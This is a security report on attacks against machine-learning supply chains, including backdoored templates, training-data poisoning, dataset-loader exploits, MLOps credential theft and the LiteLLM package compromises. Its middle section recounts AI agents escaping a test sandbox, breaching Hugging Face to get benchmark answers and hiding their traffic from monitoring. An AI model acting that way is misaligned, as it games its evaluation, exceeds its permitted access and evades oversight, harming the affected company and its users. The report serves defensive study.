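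Each file looks harmless alone. The metadata contains two random-looking strings that resemble the checksums in many settings files, and the wrapper contains an invisible marker and what looks like an integrity check. Arif and colleagues also tried putting a readable condition in the metadata alone, or a plain marker in the wrapper alone. Both versions changed the answer, but inspecting a single file was enough to find them.

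The design has practical weaknesses. The secret key must be present wherever the wrapper runs, and an attacker who only publishes files has no obvious way to put it there. Changing the wrapper's code changes its hash and switches the attack off, and developers who copy a demo usually adapt it. A careful reader of the wrapper could notice the code that edits the answer, but the researchers tested scanning tools and not human reviewers.

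In tests of the attack on fifteen language and vision-language models, the check fired correctly every time, as expected of a fixed rule that runs after the model has finished. Without a defence, the added text, a harmless banner, appeared in 90–100% of outputs. The table shows the range across the models for each defence.

| Defence | What it checks | Outputs still altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata inspection | The settings file | 71–80% |
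| Wrapper scanner | The wrapper's text | 69–78% |
| PromptShield | Prompts and model output | 66–76% |
| Partial signing with Sigstore | Weights, containers or packages, but not the wrapper or metadata | 73–82% |
| Signing the whole bundle | All files, including the wrapper and metadata | None, by design |
| TIF-BAH | The running wrapper against a trusted copy | None in a controlled test |

The partial reductions are hard to interpret. Arif and colleagues attribute them to how outputs were displayed, parsed or filtered, because the check kept firing. But success also fell, by 12 to 24 percentage points, when the weights were signed, and signing shouldn't affect whether a banner appears. The safer conclusion is that none of the first four defences stopped the attack.

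The researchers' own tool, TIF-BAH, compares a hash of the running wrapper with a trusted one, refuses to use a wrapper that doesn't match, and logs which version produced each answer. Both TIF-BAH and whole-bundle signing depend on a trustworthy original. If the attacker wrote the demo, a valid signature proves only that the attacker published it.

A wrapper could also make changes that are harder to notice than a banner. In a smaller test, the same mechanism changed a disclaimer every time but reordered recommendations in only 17% of outputs, mainly because most outputs contained no list to reorder. For the insurer, a wrapper that quietly reordered the assistant's policy recommendations would be more damaging than a banner.

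### How few poisoned documents are enough

Attackers who can get text into someone else's training data don't need to publish a model. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens at the standard setting of about 20 tokens per weight. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, the trigger and gibberish. They trained 72 models in all.

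The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. A larger training set did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to most attackers. The team also taught a model to switch from English to German, but did not test complex behaviours such as misusing tools in a particular situation. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally add, but in the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

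The insurer doesn't train a base model, so its direct exposure is in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Adding more old claims to the training data would not protect the insurer much. But the experiment assumes an attacker who writes both the questions and the answers. A contractor who writes example answers has that access, but a claimant who sends in a letter controls only part of the input.

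### Testing without knowing the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can only come across it by chance. If it appears in a fraction p of prompts, n randomly chosen test prompts include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a phrase that occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 500 prompts has about a 5% chance of including it, and it would take about 30,000 prompts to reach a 95% chance. The tester must also know the right answers, because the wrong ones may sound just as convincing.

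Attackers face a trade-off too, because a trigger has to be common enough that victims type it but rare enough that testers don't. A phrase like "please answer precisely" might come up in testing if the insurer used its staff's real questions. A meaningless string almost certainly wouldn't, but the attacker would have to get it into a prompt, for example by writing it in a claim letter.

Trying phrases that resemble a suspected trigger doesn't help much, since near misses mostly failed to activate the backdoor in the fine-tuned Llama model. Testing without the trigger can't reveal the backdoor in the template designed by Fogel and colleagues, because the model then receives exactly the same prompt as it would from the original template. An engineer can find that backdoor by reading the template, but can't find one in the weights by reading them.

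Testing does catch lost accuracy and changes that affect every answer. If the original developer publishes hashes or signatures for the weights, the insurer can check whether anyone has altered the weights since, but not whether the developer's training data was clean. Oliveira and Fiser recommend monitoring a deployed model for unusual outputs, but they report no test of how well this works, and their employer has an interest in selling such monitoring. Souly and colleagues say research is still needed on better ways to find hidden behaviour in a trained model.

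## Code execution and stolen credentials in data and training pipelines

The insurer's engineers can inspect a dozen models by hand, but not all their data. Scripts gather claim letters, web pages and published datasets by the thousand, and programs open them with nobody watching. Poisoned text does harm after a model has learned from it, but a malicious data file can do harm as soon as it is opened, because the program that opens it may follow instructions inside it on a machine that holds passwords and keys.

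### Why reading data can mean running it

A *loader* is the program that opens a dataset and turns it into rows. This is simple with plain text, but files in richer formats can refer to data stored in another file. A dataset's configuration may also contain template expressions, which the loader evaluates to locate each piece of data. Some datasets come with a Python script that the loader runs, which creates the same risk that `trust_remote_code` creates for models. Programs that convert spreadsheets, images and archives into one training format are exposed in the same way, because they have to interpret every format they accept.

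These features have legitimate uses. For example, a large dataset may be spread over thousands of files, and one template saves programmers from listing every address. cloudmagazin (2026), an IT magazine, points to similar features outside Hugging Face, in Airflow, which schedules data jobs, and dbt, which transforms data inside databases.

The machine that loads the files usually has broad access. The insurer's conversion job fetches raw claims from one storage bucket and writes cleaned text to another, so its pod needs credentials for both. The pod may also hold a database password and a service-account token. Anyone whose file makes the loader run code, or even just reveal the pod's settings, gets those credentials.

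The insurer can at least choose its sources, but Hugging Face lets anyone upload a dataset. Its documentation says that visitors can explore datasets directly in the browser. To offer this, the company's own worker processes have to open strangers' files.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had entered part of the company's production systems through the data-processing pipeline. An AI agent, a language model that uses software tools by itself, had carried out the whole attack. The company did not yet know which model the agent used or who was running it.

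Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. The agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and tried to get them.

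Most of the public detail about the intrusion comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, the first of which took place outside Hugging Face. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a retelling by the IT company noze, reports that 44% of the actions fell on Saturday 11 July, when the agent moved through Hugging Face's clusters.

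#### Two weaknesses in one loader

The agent attacked a loader that ran in Kubernetes pods and whose behavior depended on each dataset's configuration. The security company Elastic reports that the agent first tried to make the loader contact the cloud provider's instance metadata service. Those attempts failed because the loader accepted only remote addresses on an approved list.

The list did not cover files on the worker's own disk. HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers, lets a file refer to data stored in a separate file. The agent used this feature to make the loader return local files, which gave it the worker's source code and the pod's environment settings, including secrets and tokens. The agent had not yet run any code on the worker.

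The second weakness was that the loader also evaluated Jinja expressions, like those in chat templates, which let the agent run any code inside a production pod. The source code the agent had already read presumably helped it find this weakness.

Hugging Face's initial disclosure instead described the first weakness as a loader that runs Python code supplied with a dataset. A company that responded by banning dataset scripts would still have been vulnerable to the HDF5 attack, which needs no script.

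#### From one pod to several clusters

Once inside, the agent mostly used existing credentials and permissions. The table combines the main steps from noze and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026).

| What the agent found | What this gave it |
| --- | --- |
| An instance metadata service that pods could reach | The node's cloud credentials, with which it logged in to the cluster as that node and requested tokens for other components |
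| A storage driver with permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster | A privileged pod with the node's disk attached, and so full control of the node; later, programs on eleven nodes that restarted themselves |
| A private signing key among the cluster's stored secrets | The ability to issue its own valid identity tokens |
| A key for the company's internal VPN | A connection to the internal network, with 181 enrolled devices in reach |
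| A connector credential shared between clusters | Administrator rights over several clusters |
| A GitHub integration | Write access to internal source code |

The agent created the privileged pod at 19:53 UTC on 11 July, and by 22:43 it had administrator rights over several clusters. It got these rights through the shared connector, whose account someone had mistakenly put in Kubernetes' unrestricted administrators' group. noze considers that mistake more useful to the agent at that moment than all the unknown software flaws in the chain.

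Defenders had time to prepare for the route through the metadata service. Trinh and Nguyen (2023) described in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* how a pod with the wrong permissions can take over a whole cluster on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. In August 2026 they added a note saying that the agent had followed exactly this path.

Some controls held against the agent. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) counts 84 denied operations against a credential store and reports that none of the agent's attempts to change cloud resources succeeded. A list of approved connections kept it out of a managed database. It also tried to add a malicious script to Hugging Face's software builds, but a policy on what may run there blocked the script. The agent was persistent and had days to get around these controls, so its failures are good evidence that narrow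 permissions work against an automated attacker.

#### What the agent reached

The only customer content it accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest they contained solutions to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. It also read the internal database behind the dataset server, including records tied to users' search queries, but did not write to it. Hugging Face found no changes to other public models or datasets, or to Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. The published container images and packages matched their expected digests. For a company like the insurer, which only downloads from the site, this is the most important finding, because a tampered package could have reached every customer who installed it.

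*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (an August 2026 commentary) cautions that these findings have limits. The agent had write access to source code, although it shipped nothing, and logs that show no bulk copying don't prove that no data left. The evidence also comes mainly from the victim. noze found the timeline consistent with OpenAI's account but noted that no independent forensic analysis had yet confirmed it.

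#### Why it took days to stop

Hugging Face says an AI-assisted system for sorting alerts caught the intrusion. But according to noze, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, and nobody combined them or raised their priority in time.

The agent's traffic also looked ordinary because the agent ran no server of its own and passed commands and stolen data through public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. A thief's request for cloud credentials can look routine to monitoring tools too because, as Microsoft points out, AI pods often have legitimate reasons to call the instance metadata service.

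The agent compressed and scrambled much of what it sent, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the scrambling method. A company that replaced only the credentials found by that search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

Hugging Face used language models to decode the logs and rebuild the timeline. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly published weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems a second time.

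#### What Hugging Face changed

The company closed both routes through the loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. As a precaution, it began replacing other secrets and asked users to renew their access tokens. It tightened admission control, which can refuse a privileged pod before it starts, and changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. According to noze, Hugging Face has since blocked pods across the cluster from reaching the instance metadata service.

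Closing the loader routes keeps out the next person who tries the same files. The other changes are more valuable because they would also help against an intruder who got in some other way, and the loader will still read strangers' data and may have undiscovered flaws.

### Stolen logins to model platforms

Many companies keep their datasets, training runs and finished models on an MLOps (machine learning operations) platform, where staff can also deploy models. An intruder with one data scientist's login may therefore gain access to all of these without using a malicious file.

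Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, studied what an attacker can do with such a login. They work for IBM's X-Force Red, a team that simulates attacks on companies. The article has no date, but it refers to events of 2024, so it comes from that year or later. They gave an example for each of three platforms:

- On Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login that the attacker started. The attacker receives the resulting access token and uses it to download the company's models.
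- On BigML, the attacker finds an access key that someone left in public source code, and downloads private datasets.
- On Google's Vertex AI, the attacker gets malware onto an employee's computer, moves from there to a machine learning engineer's workstation and copies the Google Cloud tokens stored on it. The attacker can then export every model the engineer has access to.

If the login can change training data, an intruder can also use it for *data poisoning*. This would be a practical way to plant a backdoor in the insurer's assistant, since the intruder can write whole training examples. Poisoning is also harder to notice than theft because no large file leaves the company.

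The attacks in these examples use valid tokens to do what the tokens' owners are allowed to do, so the vendors had no flaw to patch. Customers have to limit what each login can reach, protect the places where people leave keys, and watch for unusual downloads. Hawkins and Thompson found few public detection rules for this kind of misuse. They released a tool, MLOKit, that lists and downloads datasets and models on all three platforms, so that defenders can rehearse the attacks. Attackers can use it too, but it probably saves them only some time, because it relies on the platforms' normal programming interfaces.

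A flaw in the platform itself can also leak credentials. Hawkins and Thompson cite earlier work by Nitesh Surana of Trend Micro, who found that Azure Machine Learning was writing credentials in readable form to some of its shared storage (CVE-2023-23382). Hawkins and Thompson's work is best read as a demonstration of what is possible, because they don't estimate how often attackers use stolen logins against these platforms. They also give no examples to support their claim that attackers are developing private tools to do this.

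### ModeLeak and the poisoned model on Vertex AI

The login in those examples belonged to a person, but jobs and models on a managed platform run under their own accounts. *ModeLeak*, an article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows what happens when those accounts have too much access. The article is undated too, but one screenshot shows a test of a model from December 2023, so the experiments probably took place around then. The team found two vulnerabilities in Vertex AI.

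One weakness involved *custom jobs*, which run a customer's own code to train or adapt a model. Google runs this code in a separate project that it manages, under a service account with access to the customer's project. By default, that account could read, change and delete all the customer's storage buckets and read all its tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An employee who only had permission to create custom jobs could therefore reach data the company had never meant to share with them. The team confirmed this by submitting a job that gave them a command line inside it.

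The other vulnerability let one model steal the rest. The attack worked like this:

1. The researchers exported an ordinary model from Vertex AI and found that a settings file named the container image in which the model would run.
2. They substituted an image of their own that opened a connection back to them, then imported the model and deployed it.
3. The connection gave them a command line under the service account that Vertex AI uses to answer requests. This account could read but not change things.
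4. With the account's cloud credentials they logged in to the Kubernetes clusters that served the project's models and listed what was running there.
5. They downloaded the images of all the other deployed models, then copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models from storage buckets.

Google's web console had disabled the export button for those language models, so the platform offered no official way to export them, but the underlying account could still read the files.

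Unit 42 warns that an attacker could publish a malicious model on a public model site and wait for a data scientist to import it. The researchers did not test those steps and instead deployed their own model in a test project. The publishing step is plausible, but a victim would have to accept a model that specifies its own container image, which requires more trust than downloading weights. Scanning the weights would not detect the attack, because the malicious part was in the image. The researchers took models from one customer's project and did not report reaching other customers' models.

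Google fixed both issues after Unit 42 reported them. The article describes the fixes only as removing "these specific issues" and doesn't explain how far Google narrowed the accounts' permissions.

### Which failures belong to machine learning

Machine learning mattered most at the point of entry. Hugging Face's pipeline exists to automatically open large numbers of files from strangers, so the company couldn't simply refuse them. On Vertex AI, importing a model also meant installing a program, although most users probably think of a model as data. But the mechanisms are older than these systems, and web developers have long had to guard against XML documents that make a program read local files and against user input that ends up in a template.

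Machine learning also changes what an intruder can gain. A trained model is a set of files, so an account with read-only access, like the one on Vertex AI, is enough to steal it. Unit 42 warns that an adapter can also reveal sensitive information from the data used to tune it. An intruder who changes training data can alter a model's behaviour without touching any program, which has no close equivalent in ordinary software.

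Most other failures would be familiar to anyone who runs a *build server*, the machine that turns a company's source code into finished software. Build servers run code from many people and often hold credentials that are broader than any one job needs. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* lists the weaknesses in the Hugging Face attack chain, including a fixed database password in the pod's settings, and argues that a competent human tester would have recognised every one. Anzenna sells security products, but the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar conclusion, that exposed service credentials enabled most of the attack and that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

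The ordinary failures probably decided how much damage the attacks could do. If Hugging Face's loader had been sound, the agent would have needed another way in, and it had already tried several. If pods had been blocked from the metadata service and the shared connector had been given normal permissions, the flawed loader would have exposed only one pod's secrets, which is still a serious problem. On Vertex AI, the custom image would have done far less harm under an account that could read only its own model. In the IBM examples, the way in was also ordinary, and only what was stolen was specific to machine learning.

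Speed makes these old weaknesses more dangerous. Companies have often tolerated overly broad permissions because an attacker would need skill and patience to combine them, but the agent kept returning to earlier leads for four and a half days. noze suggests that companies running Kubernetes start by asking their engineers which accounts belong to the unrestricted administrators' group, and why.

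## Compromised packages, build tools and container images

A *supply-chain attack* compromises a victim through a component that the victim installs from someone else. In March and again in October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source LLM gateway that the insurer could easily be running, and the malware reached companies that had only installed the package. The intruder at Hugging Face did not manage to tamper with the packages that other companies install.

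### One command, many packages

To set up the gateway, an engineer runs one command with pip, Python's standard installer. If the engineer doesn't name a version, pip takes the newest one on PyPI. It then reads the list of other packages that LiteLLM needs, picks a version of each, reads their lists in turn, and continues until nothing is missing. LiteLLM is a *direct dependency* of the insurer's system. Everything else pip installs this way is an *indirect dependency*, and the engineer may never have heard of it.

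Many of these lists give a range instead of an exact version, such as 2.0 or later, and pip normally picks the newest version in the range. Two builds of the same image on consecutive days can therefore contain different code even though nobody at the insurer has changed anything. A company can also run LiteLLM without having chosen it, because agent frameworks and other AI tools install it as a dependency, as LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned after the March attack.

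A container image brings in more outside software, since it usually starts from a *base image* that someone else built, with its own operating-system packages and Python libraries. The build pipeline then downloads tools to compile, test and scan the software. These tools may not be included in the finished image, but they often run on a machine that holds the credentials for publishing it.

### How a bad component gets in

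Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some have names that resemble popular packages, a trick known as *typosquatting*, and others depend on their authors persuading people to install them. Users create 700 to 800 projects on PyPI every day, so its staff can't inspect them all.

An attack called *dependency confusion* works even if nobody mistypes a package name. Suppose the insurer keeps a package called `claims-tools` on a private index, and its build machines also search PyPI. An outsider can register the same name on PyPI with a higher version number, and pip will choose the outsider's package because it looks newer. The insurer can prevent this by restricting its build machines to one index that serves the internal packages and passes on approved public ones.

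An attacker who steals a maintainer's publishing token can put malware into the real package, so even users who type the right name install it. Version tags create a similar problem because anyone with write access to a code repository or container registry can point a tag at different code, unless the owner has locked it. A pipeline that uses the same tag as last week may therefore get different code, as in Oliveira and Fiser's test with an altered image.

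An outdated base image is dangerous even if nobody has attacked its supplier. The image is a snapshot, so a flaw that researchers publish next month stays in it until the insurer rebuilds on a newer base.

### What developers of AI projects report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied the security problems that AI developers discuss. They collected about 2.2 million discussions and issue reports from Hugging Face and GitHub. They started from 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one like and one download, and followed the links on the model pages to GitHub.

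Only about 1% of the posts contained words such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". The researchers labelled 723 posts by hand, trained a small language model on them, and used it to find security-related posts without those words. It selected 312,868 posts, or 14%. They then analysed a sample of 753 in detail and identified 32 kinds of security issue and 24 kinds of solution.

Dependency incompatibilities and unsafe deserialisation were among the most frequent issues. Problems with models and data often had no concrete solution. The study counts accidents that make a system unavailable as security issues, so many of the dependency problems may involve incompatible packages rather than malicious ones. The total of 312,868 is rough, since the researchers tested the classifier on only 100 posts, 18 of them security-related.

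The posts can still serve as an early warning. When attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a model package, developers noticed a problem with the PyPI release and discussed it on GitHub. Projects that depended on the package, such as ComfyUI, separately reported the problem after finding hidden cryptocurrency miners in their applications.

### The scanner that opened the way to LiteLLM

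The attackers who reached LiteLLM in March 2026 started with Trivy, an open-source security scanner owned by Aqua Security. Trivy checks software for published vulnerabilities, and many companies run it automatically in their build pipelines.

*Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the break-in at Trivy to an automated GitHub job that ran outside contributors' code with the project's own privileges. An attacker used the job to steal an access token. Aqua, Trivy's developer, disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, and Aqua said the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets during that period, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

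The table follows the timeline in Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), which links all these events to TeamPCP, a criminal group.

| Date in March 2026 | What the attackers did |
| --- | --- |
| 19 | Published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 and moved the version tags of Trivy's GitHub Actions to malicious code |
| 20–22 | Used stolen tokens to republish dozens of JavaScript packages with a worm inside, which stole more tokens |
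| 23 | Compromised GitHub Actions and editor extensions of Checkmarx, another security company |
| 24 | Published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI |
| 27 | Published two malicious versions of telnyx, a telephone-service package, on PyPI |

A GitHub Action is a ready-made step that other projects can include in their automated jobs, usually by naming a version tag. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's main Action to malicious code, so projects that had deliberately stayed on an old version also ran it. The code searched the memory of the program running the job for secrets, looked in the usual places for credentials, and sent everything to a domain that resembled Aqua's. If that failed and the job had a suitable GitHub token, the code created a public repository and put the stolen data there.

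LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy, but according to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, it used a script that installed the newest version on every run without checking a hash, rather than relying on the moved tags. The malicious release stole the pipeline's credentials, which the attackers used to publish on PyPI. PyPI also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM says only that it believes the compromise originated with Trivy and that the attackers may have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account.

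The attackers uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's official release process. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the project's GitHub repository had no matching release. Reviewing the source code there would not have revealed the malware.

### Why the second version was worse

In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the file that runs the gateway. The code ran only when a program imported that file, so a script that used LiteLLM just to call a model might never have triggered it.

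Version 1.82.8 also contained a `.pth` file. Python executes certain lines in such files every time it starts, so any Python program in the same environment started the malware, even if it didn't use LiteLLM. If the insurer had installed 1.82.8 on the machine that cleans its claims data, the next cleaning script would have run the malware.

This trick also led to the attack's discovery. The malware started a second Python process to do its work, that process read the `.pth` file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes this as an accident. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, experienced the crash, traced it to the package and published his findings.

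### From a bad package to a whole cluster

The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, configuration files, command histories, private encryption keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also requested temporary credentials from the cloud provider's instance metadata service and tried to read the company's secrets from Amazon's service for storing secrets. A gateway is a particularly good target for this kind of theft because it stores provider keys.

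After encrypting this data and sending it to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's, the malware installed a backdoor, disguised as a telemetry service, that asked the attackers' server for a new program to run about every 50 minutes. If it found a Kubernetes service-account token, it went further:

1. It used the token to list all the nodes in the cluster and to read secrets from every part of it.
2. On each node it started a privileged pod, in the section of the cluster reserved for Kubernetes' own components.
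3. Each pod mounted the node's whole disk and installed the same backdoor on the node.

These steps work only if the token's account may read secrets and create privileged pods. An LLM gateway needs neither permission, but an administrator may have granted them for convenience. A storage driver with excessive rights helped the intruder at Hugging Face in the same way. With such a token, the attackers can install the backdoor on the nodes, outside the container, where it remains after victims delete the bad package or replace the pod. Datadog therefore advises victims to rebuild critical systems from clean images and replace every credential the malware could have reached.

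### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM says the packages went live at 10:39 UTC and PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, with the first report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

The download figures favour PyPI's account. LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, and PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions:

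- 40 minutes × 1,700 ≈ 68,000 installations
- 152 minutes × 1,700 ≈ 258,000 installations

The downloads exceed the number of installations normally expected in 40 minutes, but equal about 46% of those expected in 152 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and took the newest. This is only an estimate because installation rates vary over the day. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, which is sensible whichever account is right.

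The number of victims is less certain. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Attackers didn't necessarily enter the systems of every linked company, since a settings file stolen from one company can also mention its customers and suppliers.

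### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, moving security scans into isolated environments, separating testing from publishing, ending its use of long-lived publishing tokens, and signing its container images. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a key exposed in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* give further details, which together produce this sequence:

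1. On 27 May, LiteLLM published a configuration file by mistake. It contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave full access to all the project's repositories.
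3. With this access, the attacker ran build jobs that leaked secrets, and obtained the tokens of two more engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker changed the release process so that it took its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm`. The real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`, without the first hyphen.
5. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token, approved it with another's and used a third account to delete the logs.

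LiteLLM normally allowed only an account tied to a specific office laptop to publish releases. It had relaxed this rule earlier the same week so that two engineers could deliver bug fixes every day.

The malware again ran whenever Python started. It was on PyPI for less than two hours, but this time the attackers also reached the container images. The tags "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to a malicious image for more than two and a half hours. Users of the official image had been safe in March because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies, but in October any cluster that pulled "latest" during that time got the malware.

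The security company Wiz put downloads of the malicious version at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). LiteLLM had about 23 million weekly downloads at the time, according to Help Net Security, so the malicious version accounted for roughly a fifth of the downloads expected while it was on PyPI. In March the share was nearly half. The drop may mean that more companies had started to pin their versions, though the figures come from different sources.

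Within about four and a half hours, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. Wiz links this to *LLMjacking*, which means using someone else's model access without permission and at the owner's expense.

### Pinning by hash

A *lock file* lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency and a hash of each package file. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. PyPI warns that the list of versions from `pip freeze` doesn't count as a lock file because it contains no hashes.

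An insurer that installed from an existing lock file would have avoided the malicious PyPI packages in both attacks. Without a lock file, its risk depended on how often it rebuilt its image. One fresh build a day, at a random time, had about a one-in-ten chance of falling within the 152-minute window in March, and with ten evenly spaced builds a day, at least one was certain to fall within it.

A hash, like an image's digest, doesn't show that a file is harmless. An engineer who updated the lock file at noon UTC on 24 March would have pinned the malware, and every later build would have installed it.

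Pinning also has to include the tools that build the image. LiteLLM pinned the packages in its official image, but its pipeline still fetched the newest version of Trivy. After the attack, LiteLLM pinned Trivy to version 0.69.3. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko say this ensures that only the trusted version is installed, but the code they reproduce doesn't check a hash, so someone who replaced the file for version 0.69.3 could repeat the attack. For GitHub Actions, PyPI recommends pinning to the hash of an exact code version instead of a tag, which would have protected workflows from the moved tags.

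Leaving out a package is safer than pinning it. On 11 May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, Mistral's Python package for using its models. LiteLLM (2026) was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install the package. The insurer can't avoid every package, but it can remove those that save only a few lines of code.

### Waiting before upgrading

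PyPI also recommends a *dependency cooldown*, which makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day wait would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October, and of telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. Unlike a lock file, the delay also protects engineers who upgrade deliberately.

Delaying the installation of new releases works only if someone finds the malware during the wait. In March, the malware was discovered largely because a bug in it crashed a computer, and a version without the bug might have gone undetected for more than three days. In October, several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). If companies like these keep checking new releases, a short delay should catch most attacks of this kind, but it offers little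 protection against malware that stays inactive for weeks.

The delay also postpones urgent fixes. LiteLLM (2026) fixed several serious flaws in its own code during the year, and a gateway that waits three days to install such a fix stays vulnerable during that time. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a scanner for known flaws, and notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. The delay setting in pip wouldn't have protected LiteLLM from the malicious Trivy, because the pipeline didn't install Trivy through pip.

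### Short-lived publishing credentials

An ordinary PyPI token works until someone revokes it, so a thief can use it days later. With *Trusted Publishing*, a project registers a particular build process with PyPI, and PyPI then gives that process short-lived tokens. This would have made the March attack much harder, because there would have been no permanent publishing token to steal through Trivy.

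LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishing by October. The attackers then took control of the build process, so they didn't need to steal a publishing token. LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The image's signature was also valid, which limits what a customer can learn by checking it. PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release, but the attackers had the tokens of both people they needed.

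The damage in October came from the engineers' GitHub tokens, which no one had replaced with short-lived ones. Both attacks also exploited a failure to revoke old credentials, at Aqua in March and at LiteLLM between May and October. A company that installed either malicious release has to revoke every key the malware could have read, including keys that show no sign of misuse.

### Scanning for known flaws

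Trivy and similar scanners compare the software in an image with public lists of known vulnerabilities. They are good at finding an outdated base image, but a backdoor that an attacker published an hour ago isn't on any list yet. The advisory for the March packages, reproduced in Openwall (2026), was published at 16:15 UTC, about three hours after PyPI quarantined them. From then on, a scanner could help companies find machines that still had the bad versions. Datadog's tool for blocking malicious packages during installation also blocks only those that someone has already identified.

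A scanner is also third-party software, and the attackers got in through one in March. Giving up scanning would leave old flaws in place, so the insurer should run the scanner in a separate job that has no publishing tokens or cloud credentials, and copy only its report back into the pipeline. A malicious scanner could still falsify the report or copy the image, but it couldn't publish anything in the insurer's name.

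## Inference and management services left open to the internet

An attacker who can send requests to the insurer's inference server doesn't need a tampered package. Researchers keep finding thousands of inference servers exposed to the public internet, usually because someone changed an ordinary setting rather than because of a software bug. The tools that monitor GPUs and assign jobs to machines are exposed in the same way.

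### How a private server becomes public

Suppose one of the insurer's engineers wants to try a new model and installs Ollama on a rented cloud machine. Ollama doesn't ask for a login, which is reasonable for a program meant for one person's computer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, explains that Ollama by default listens only on *localhost*, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The protection disappears in a few steps:

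1. The engineer wants to use the model from her laptop, so she tells Ollama to listen on all the machine's network interfaces. According to TechInformed, Ollama's documentation explains the one setting that does this.
2. If Ollama runs in a container, it has to listen more widely anyway, because a container has its own localhost that nothing outside can reach. The engineer then connects a port on the host to the container. Docker, a common tool for running containers, opens that port on every interface of the host unless she names one.
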